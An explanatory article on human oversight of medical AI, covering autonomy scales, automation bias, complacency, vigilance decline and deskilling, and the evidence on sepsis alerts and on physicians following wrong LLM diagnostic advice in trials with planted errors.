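# Human oversight of AI in medicine: choosing autonomy levels and checking whether vigilance drops

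## Autonomy levels and the ways human oversight fails

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person, usually a clinician but sometimes an operator or the patient, checks what an AI system produces or does and corrects it when it is wrong. Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on it. Software now warns of sepsis, reads scans, doses insulin and, in Utah, renews prescriptions, and all of it sometimes makes mistakes. Whether a person catches them depends partly on the system's autonomy level, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person's approval. It also depends on how people behave after working with the system for an hour, a month or a year. Psychologists and engineers studied autonomy levels and human behavior around automation in cockpits and control rooms long before medical AI was common, and most of the vocabulary comes from that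 research.

### One scan at three autonomy levels

Three hospitals could use software in different ways to check a head CT scan for bleeding inside the skull after a patient falls. In the first, the software only outlines a suspicious area. A radiologist reads the whole scan, agrees or disagrees with the outline, and signs the report. In the second, the software writes the report and releases it to the emergency department after ten minutes, unless a radiologist who can see the queue holds it back. In the third, the software releases the report immediately, and a radiologist reviews a sample of the previous month's reports.

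The algorithm could be identical in all three hospitals, with the same error rate, but the hospitals differ in how an error reaches the patient. In the first, a radiologist has to agree with the error. In the second, a radiologist has to miss it for ten minutes. In the third, the error reaches the patient without any further failure.

The first hospital has what is usually called a human in the loop, a person who approves each decision. The other two have a human on the loop, who watches or audits and can step in. "On the loop" covers two different jobs. A figure by Koen Cobbaert in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the library of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, separates them. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for the user before it continues. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts by itself while a user watches and can intervene.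 With no control, it does the same, but the user cannot intervene in time. The radiologist who audits last month's reports may improve next month's, but can do nothing for the patient whose bleed the software missed. Some devices are hybrids, with direct or supervisory control over certain functions and none over others.

Reducing human control does not always reduce safety. In the same chapter's example of a machine learning robot for eye surgery, the surgeon may be too slow and know too little about the device's state to intervene well as it acts. The most effective supervision in that case may be continuous oversight plus periodic review of results, for individual patients or groups of patients.

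A single scale from manual to automatic also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation. For the head scan, the split looks like this.

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
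|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The radiologist scrolls through the raw images | Software sharpens the images and picks out the ones to show |
| Analysing it | The radiologist judges by eye how large a dense area is | Software measures its volume |
| Deciding | The radiologist names the finding | Software labels the scan "bleeding" or "no bleeding" |
| Acting | The radiologist phones the ward | Software sends the report and pages the surgeon |

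An implantable defibrillator is highly automated in all four functions: it senses the heart's rhythm, interprets it, decides that a shock is necessary and delivers one. A program that only removes noise from images is highly automated in the first function and not automated in the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers choosing among these combinations to consider the effect on human performance first, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. They put human performance first because automation changes the work left for people, who may be poorly suited to the new work.

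### Two scales for medicine

In *Defining autonomy in medical AI* (2020), Bitterman and colleagues proposed a graded scale for medicine. They argued that the autonomy a developer intends for a system is critical to assessing its risk, but that nobody had defined the range of autonomy in a nuanced way. People commonly called systems either assistive or autonomous. The scale keeps those two headings and divides them into five levels, using three criteria: who is responsible for monitoring the patient and responding, whether there is a backup decision-maker, and how narrow the system's medical domain, health-care setting and population are. At level 3, the clinician is a backup operator. At level 5, a system would work by itself in any medical setting, which they thought unlikely to be safe in the near term because each new domain and population needs its own clinical evaluation. Because the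 scale takes narrowness into account, a program that screens adults with diabetes for one eye disease can run without a clinician and still sit below the top level.

David Lyell of Macquarie University in Australia started from the other end, with devices already on the American market. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* describes the three levels that came out of his research:

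- With an assistive device, the work of device and clinician overlaps, and the clinician decides. In breast screening both look for possible cancers, and the clinician has to agree or disagree with each mark.
- With autonomous information, the device contributes something separate, such as a measurement of heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the clinician uses it to reach a diagnosis.
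- With an autonomous decision, the device settles the clinical question. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and a general practitioner can refer the patient to a specialist without interpreting the photographs.

Lyell's first sample held 49 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by February 2020. Of these, 23 were assistive, 12 provided autonomous information and 14 made autonomous decisions. A follow-up, *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), applied the same levels to 104 devices approved between May 2021 and April 2023. Of these, 52% were assistive, 27% provided autonomous information and 21% made autonomous decisions. The share making autonomous decisions fell from 29% to 21%, but the samples are small, so the drop may mean little. Both samples predate most medical products built on large language models.

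Most of the 14 deciding devices in the first sample were triage programs, which decide which scans are urgent so that a radiologist gets to them sooner, but leave the diagnosis to the radiologist. Lyell's team worked from the descriptions and indications in FDA approval documents, so "assistive" describes how clinicians are supposed to use a device, which may differ from how they actually use it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, point out that a vendor can sell a product as decision support while clinicians under time pressure use it as decision substitution, adopting its recommendation with little or no assessment of their own. They argue that if an algorithm is too complex for anyone to assess its reasons in the time available, the result is substitution, however the product is labelled.

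Lyell's practical concern is training, because clinicians who do not know a device's autonomy level do not know which checks they are responsible for. They also need to know its context of use, meaning the task, patients, setting, time pressure and users for which a hospital deploys it. Macquarie University notes that a device that supports diagnosis in adults is often unsuitable for children. Technical standards for devices also include autonomy scales in their annexes, but no autonomy scale can show whether the user is checking anything.

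### Too much reliance, too little, and too much interference

Two of the terms for failed oversight, automation bias and automation complacency, describe a state of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, as when a doctor sees "normal ECG" printed above a tracing and does not measure the intervals. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. For example, a pharmacist who once recalculated every dose the software proposed might recalculate only one in twenty after a thousand correct ones.

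Janhonen and colleagues discuss a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which AI improved clinicians' overall diagnostic accuracy and efficiency. Yet nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using the AI were associated with its misleading effect, at every level of expertise. In interviews, the clinicians were optimistic about their performance with the AI and denied that it had misled them. Automation bias can therefore occur even when AI improves overall performance, and an organisation will probably not detect it by asking its staff.

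The remaining terms describe countable outcomes. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, or missing what it failed to flag. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing a blood thinner after software labels a normal heart rhythm as atrial fibrillation. If software marks nothing on a mammogram and the radiologist misses a cancer she would have found alone, that is an error of omission.

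Researchers do not fully agree on which state of mind produces which error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, and studied both when the automation first failed after a run of correct performance. In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both omissions and commissions to automation bias, and treated bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. For a hospital, this dispute matters less than counting both errors, because an audit that covers only cases where the AI gave wrong advice will miss any lesion on which it gave no advice.

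Under-reliance is ignoring or rejecting the AI when it is right. For example, a nurse who has dismissed forty false sepsis alarms also dismisses the forty-first, which is correct. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause. It also uses "abuse" for when managers and designers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform. This term is useful because it moves part of the blame from the nurse to whoever set the alarm threshold.

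Excessive intervention is overriding or adjusting a system so often that results are worse than if the person had left it alone. Suppose an insulin pump is already raising its dose after a meal, and the wearer, alarmed by a high reading, adds insulin by hand, then adds more, and their blood sugar falls too low. Each addition may have looked sensible at the time, so a review of single decisions could easily miss the harm, which shows up only in the whole sequence.

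Reducing one of these failures can increase another. If a hospital warns its staff about over-reliance, they may follow fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones. Counting only the first kind of error would make the warning look like a success.

### Minutes, months and the difference between them

An overseer may miss an AI's mistake because they have been watching for too long, have stopped expecting mistakes, or can no longer recognise one. These causes look the same in an incident report, but they develop at different speeds and need different remedies.

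The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare events during continuous watching. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with his clock test, in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and responded to occasional double steps. Detection declined by about 10% after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers have since repeated the finding with many other tasks. In general, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Mackworth also found that interrupting the session with a telephone call could restore performance.

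How much vigilance drops depends on the task. When 48 men watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours in the 1970s, those with sixteen targets on the screen got slower at noticing changes, while those with four or eight showed no slowing. Reading scans also differs from watching a dial, because each scan is new and requires a judgement. The medical task most like the clock test is probably that of a radiologist who watches a queue of automatic reports, nearly all of them correct, for the rare one to hold back.

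Complacency can develop without a long session because it grows with experience of a system that works, and there is no obvious reason why a break should undo it. In the experiments behind Parasuraman and Manzey's account, volunteers typically did several jobs at once. In one well-known set-up, they steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation dealt with faults on the engine gauges, and they were supposed to notice any fault the automation missed. Volunteers overlooked many of these failures when the automation's reliability was constant, but caught far more when it alternated between high and low. Competition for attention was essential, since people who had only the gauges to watch did well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions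 did not prevent automation bias either.

Developers work hard to make medical AI consistent, but busy people stop checking consistent automation. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a partly self-driving car that might go 100,000 kilometres before an accident, by which time the driver may trust it too much to take back control in time. A hospital can plant test cases with known errors in the normal work, which helps keep doctors alert and measures their vigilance without making the diagnostic program itself less reliable.

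Checking less is not always a mistake. If a program makes one error in ten thousand cases and a proper check takes five minutes, checking every case takes clinicians more than 800 hours for each error, time they could have spent on other patients. Complacency is a failure when checking drops below what the error rate and the possible harm justify. But the clinician seldom knows the error rate, and if she has stopped checking, she cannot notice that it has risen.

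Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after regular use of automation. It develops over months, and rest does not reduce it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) cite endoscopists who regularly worked with AI and then performed worse at detecting precancerous growths without it. They also worry that trainees may never acquire the skill, a problem called "never skilling".

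Deskilling weakens oversight even when the overseer is alert and suspicious, because someone who cannot read an ECG cannot tell when the AI has misread one. Scheduling more breaks might reduce the vigilance decrement but would not prevent deskilling. Practising without AI might preserve a doctor's skill, but the doctor could still fail to check the AI's output.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the lesson from aviation

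In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator that designers hoped to eliminate. Designers think of the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not automate, and must also watch the automated ones and take over when the automation fails.

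People are poorly suited to both of the jobs automation leaves them, monitoring and taking over. Monitoring a process in which almost nothing happens is like Mackworth's clock test, but with higher stakes. Taking over requires manual skill and a sense of the current state of the process, and both fade when the machine does the routine work. Operators also have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which is when they need more skill than usual. If a plant uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, it also makes little sense to ask that person to confirm in real time that each decision is correct. The paper is famous for the irony that follows from these problems, which is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, as Bainbridge put it.

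Bainbridge's argument applies fairly well to the head scan. A radiologist who reads thirty scans a day sees many normal ones and learns what normal looks like. If software handled the normal scans and passed on only the doubtful ones, the radiologist would get the hardest cases with less of the experience needed to read them. But Bainbridge was writing about control rooms and offered no measurements from clinics, so the size of the effect in any medical task has to be measured in studies of that task.

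*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on *Ironies of Automation* but takes a more hopeful view. It criticizes engineers for treating human variability as a liability to be eliminated or controlled through training, procedures, design and automation, and argues that few of those solutions would work without people who adapt. This complicates medical oversight. A clinician who departs from the AI's recommendation because something about the patient seems off is doing her job, but at that moment nobody can tell whether she is right to override the AI or is relying on it too little. Only the outcome or a later review will show which it was.

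Aviation has dealt with these problems for longer than any other field. Ong and colleagues, who are eye doctors and aviation specialists, including members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describe an "automation paradox" in which automation erodes skill and awareness, creating a need for more automation. A senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger colleagues who depended on the autopilot and the coloured course line on their displays, and who lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. Reforms from the late 1970s onwards were based on the recognition that automation changes human responsibility without removing it.

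They did not end the problem. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to hold their speed on the approach to San Francisco and did not realise that they had misconfigured it. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The crash killed three passengers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, and injured many more. In the terms above, this was an error of omission. It was made by professionals in an industry with mature safety rules, so a training module on automation bias seems unlikely to protect a hospital.

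Airlines go well beyond such a module. They encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Pilots compare altitude, fuel and time to destination with the flight plan at regular intervals, which gives them something to do while monitoring. European Union rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing have a standing instruction to reduce it step by step, or disconnect it, until they do.

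Ong and colleagues want medicine to adopt versions of these habits, with clinicians as pilots in command and AI as a "digital copilot". They favour high automation with high clinician agency, and warn that clinicians may become complacent if their agency is low when automation is high. Their perspective article does not test whether a clinic can keep agency high as automation increases.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with aviation has limits. Patients don't come in standard types as aircraft do, and they make choices of their own. Healthcare also often lacks aviation's well-funded central governance. An autoland system has certified limits for crosswind and other conditions, and pilots may not use it outside them. A large language model can produce a confident but wrong answer with no equivalent warning, and Ong and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build one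 that works within such clearly defined limits.

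## Sepsis alerts: what happens when clinicians stop responding

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. About 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse, have many other causes, so hospitals use software to look for patients whom staff may have missed. The software has a low autonomy level. It continuously gathers and analyses data but does not treat patients, so an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

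### From score to response

The Epic Sepsis Model is a product of Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on 66 features of the record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The clinician can then examine the patient, order blood cultures and antibiotics, or dismiss the alert.

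Most of these alerts are false, even when the model is fairly accurate. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals in the Boston area in 2024, while the model ran silently and staff could not see its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays (the prevalence). At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis before it began (the sensitivity) and left unflagged 87.6% of the stays without sepsis (the specificity). Those percentages give roughly these counts:

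| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Only 650 of the 4,482 flagged stays involved sepsis, which is 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, then:

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

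The model wrongly flags only 12.4% of stays without sepsis, but those stays outnumber stays with sepsis 29 to 1. If one stay in five involved sepsis, 56% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. At the actual prevalence of 3.3%, specificity would have to be about 98% for half the alerts to be correct.

The ratio is worse for the person receiving the alerts, because the table counts each stay once and a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues also judged predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only about 4% of the positive predictions were right, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

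### The first Epic model and TREWS

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital had adopted, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. By those figures, the model flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations and missed about 1,700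 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. Another possible cause is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When a score rises because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, the doctor learns nothing new from it.

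Johns Hopkins put more effort into how clinicians respond to alerts. Its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) let a clinician open the alert, see the analysis behind it and record whether the patient had sepsis. At one community hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and flagged 31,591, of which about a quarter involved sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Yet they confirmed sepsis in only 71% of the evaluated patients whom researchers later classified as having it. The remaining cases look like under-reliance, though the researchers had the benefit of hindsight.

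Adams and colleagues (2022) studied deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

It is hard to say how much of that difference the response caused, because confirmation of alerts was not randomized. TREWS users were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients without key sepsis symptoms, for severely ill patients, and during evening and night shifts. Some of those patients were probably more likely to die regardless of the response. Adjustment helps only with measured differences. Both groups had alerts, so even a perfect adjustment would give the benefit of responding promptly to TREWS, not the benefit of installing it.

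### Current alerts

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Correct alerts came early enough to act on, a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

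The new version still produced many false alarms. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

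Far fewer researchers have checked whether alerts help patients. Only three of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured clinical outcomes in practice. The randomised evidence is mostly about how quickly patients are treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials in emergency care. In one, with 598 patients, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, at a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. But another 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, includes a trial that found no material effect on the sepsis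 outcomes it measured.

Claims about deaths rest largely on weaker study designs. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes Korean hospitals that introduced alerts at different times. Among admissions with sepsis, 9.82% of patients died under standard care and 6.66% with the alerts. Antibiotic changes and critical care did not come significantly sooner, so it is unclear how the alerts would have prevented the deaths. *Digital innovation in healthcare* covers 718,000 patients in four National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced their screening tools, but when the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the reduction was significant in only two of three trusts. Sepsis alerts therefore seem more likely to speed up antibiotics than to reduce deaths.

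### Whether repeated alerts wear people down

Alert fatigue is the dismissal of alerts because there are too many of them or too many are irrelevant. It leads to under-reliance. A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because if 85% of alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses 85% of them may be right every time. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The paper recommends looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

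Responses to alerts might fall for two main reasons. One is overload, in which a clinician has too many alerts and too little time to sort them. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. Cutting the number of alerts should help with overload, while changing how an alert looks might help more with desensitisation.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance did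 not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

These reminders were for vaccines and routine tests, which are much less urgent than sepsis, and the sickest patients may also have generated the most reminders. But clinicians at the TREWS hospitals were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after a day with many alerts, while a high number of admissions had no significant effect. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were more likely to respond, which is the opposite of desensitisation.

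The evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode. On balance, the number and repetition of alerts look like better targets than the age of an alert or the number of patients per clinician. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that a paediatric intensive care unit had 895 sepsis alerts for 406 patients in three months, and 54% were repeats.

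### When no alert is taken as good news

The opposite failure is an error of omission. In *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) imagines a new nurse who notices that a patient is getting slightly worse but delays telling anyone because the system has not flagged anything. The example is not based on data, but it is plausible. NHS staff interviewed for *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* thought that alerts were more useful to less experienced colleagues, and junior staff said that alerts gave them more confidence to investigate. Someone who relies on alerts for that confidence may be less willing to raise a concern without one.

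The absence of an alert is weak evidence of safety. In the Boston data, the risk of sepsis was 3.3% across all stays and 1.5% among those the model did not flag. The unflagged stays still included 399 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. A nurse who has seen a patient deteriorate has much stronger evidence than a missing alert provides.

Sometimes the model has not produced a usable score. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the screen looks the same for "low risk" and "no reliable score yet", staff cannot tell which one applies.

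Validation studies probably also undercount this failure. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the lack of an alert reassured clinicians and they never treated the infection, the case would not be counted as a miss.

### Fewer alerts, higher thresholds or a dedicated reviewer

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to mute them for a while after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false. In an hour-by-hour analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, muting reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have come just before sepsis began. This may overstate the harm, since a clinician who has had one alert may watch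 the patient more closely. Losing the later alerts matters most when the clinician has dismissed the first one and moved on. A hospital could mute repeats but let an alert through if the score rises sharply, although it would need to test that rule on its own records.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alerts true but misses more patients. Hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Emory's threshold would have missed many more of Michigan's patients. A hospital can use a better model to catch more cases, reduce false alarms, or do some of both. At Michigan, the first version caught 33% of cases in the 2021 study with a positive predictive value of 12%, and the second caught 60% with 13%. The two studies counted cases slightly differently, but at those thresholds the improvement went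 almost entirely into catching more sepsis rather than reducing false alarms.

Sending alerts to a dedicated reviewer changes who deals with the false ones without changing the model's accuracy. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and passed their findings to the hospitals' rapid-response teams, which spared bedside staff most of the interruptions. Fewer patients died within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold at hospitals with the programme than at hospitals still waiting for it. The hospitals introduced the model, the nurses and the response procedure together, so the comparison cannot show how much the reviewers contributed.

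The workload looks manageable for a small team. The Boston data had 4,482 flagged stays over 77 days, or about 58 a day across three hospitals. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take around ten hours a day. Having every nurse on every ward review alerts would be a poor use of their time. The team would still spend most of the day on false alarms, though, and would never see the patients the model had failed to flag. The hospital would have to check the reviewers' vigilance too, and ward staff would still need to call for help when no alert had appeared.

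## Diagnostic advice: how often physicians follow wrong AI answers

A sepsis alert flags a patient, and the clinician has to work out what is wrong. A large language model such as ChatGPT can also suggest a diagnosis, list the findings for and against it, and propose tests. Its autonomy level is still low, because the physician decides whether to consult it and what to do with the answer. But its wrong advice can be harder to reject than a false alarm, partly because it is written as fluently as correct advice. A nurse can often dismiss an alert after looking at the patient, while a physician who doubts a diagnosis has to find a better one.

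To measure how often physicians catch wrong AI advice, researchers write short descriptions of patients, known as vignettes, and deliberately pair some of them with incorrect advice. They then compare the results of physicians who received incorrect advice with those of physicians who received correct advice.

### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well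 as the usual reference sources.

The researchers gave 22 of the physicians the original recommendations and the other 22 a version with errors inserted into three of the six. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The vignettes came in random order so that physicians could not use a pattern to detect the errors.

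For each vignette, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9, and any other single item at most 1. A physician who chose the wrong final diagnosis therefore lost most of the marks, however good the rest of the answer was.

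Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer, because half of the second group's advice was correct and some physicians never looked at it. If the correct advice did no harm, the whole loss came from the three vignettes with wrong advice, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If only those physicians lost points, they lost about 40 on each of the three vignettes. This estimate is rough because physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may have been less sure of the answer.

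The trial was also small. Twenty-two physicians saw three flawed recommendations each, so the result rests on at most 66 answers and on three sets of errors that the researchers chose. Cruder errors would probably have misled fewer physicians. A hospital can't use the 14 points to estimate how often AI would mislead its own staff.

The trial also doesn't measure the course's effect, because every physician had taken it. The drop might have been even larger among untrained physicians. But after 20 hours of teaching, these physicians were clearly still vulnerable to errors they should have had the knowledge to spot.

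### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the drop is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Physicians who get false information from a textbook or a senior colleague probably also make worse diagnoses, and that is not usually called automation bias. The Lahore trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and neither received the same errors from another source.

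Two more groups would settle it. They would receive the same recommendations, word for word, but the researchers would attribute them to an experienced colleague. One group would get the correct version and the other the version with errors. Automation bias in the strict sense would then be the difference between two drops:

automation bias = (score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with a colleague's correct advice − score with a colleague's wrong advice)

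If the colleague's errors also lower scores by 14 points, believing that the advice came from an AI made no difference, and the physicians were simply misinformed. If they lower scores by only 5 points, the other 9 come from that belief. Researchers would also need a group that gets no advice to find out whether partly wrong AI advice is worse than none. Correct advice presumably raised the scores of the physicians who received it, so some of the 14-point gap may be help that the other group missed rather than harm from wrong advice.

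*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this kind of control in a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians assessed vignettes of urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some learned that the signal was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The two signals were equally accurate, so the design isolates the effect of the label.

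An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), gave physicians advice on eight cases and attributed it either to an AI or to human experts. Accurate advice improved diagnoses regardless of its stated source, according to *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. When the advice was wrong, 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced readers gave an incorrect diagnosis. The label mattered little, at least for accurate advice, which supports the objection to some extent. But the advice did not come from a chatbot that could write a persuasive paragraph about each patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

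A hospital's choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. If physicians respond to wrong AI advice as they would to wrong advice from anyone, training on the peculiarities of AI may do little, and a more accurate model or a second, independent source would probably help more. AI errors can also spread more widely than a colleague's, because the same model can give the same wrong answer to every physician who asks about a similar patient.

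### Counting correct judgements that AI reverses

Researchers can also ask each physician the same question twice, once without AI and once with it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. One common method requires at least 25% tumour cells.

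The experts assessed 20 images without AI help and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates were the real output of a working program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 assessments, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to move from the wrong side to the correct one. Errors at this threshold could affect the choice of treatment. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because people's estimates vary between two viewings of the same image even without AI.

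Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without it. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The countdown may not reproduce the pressure of a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

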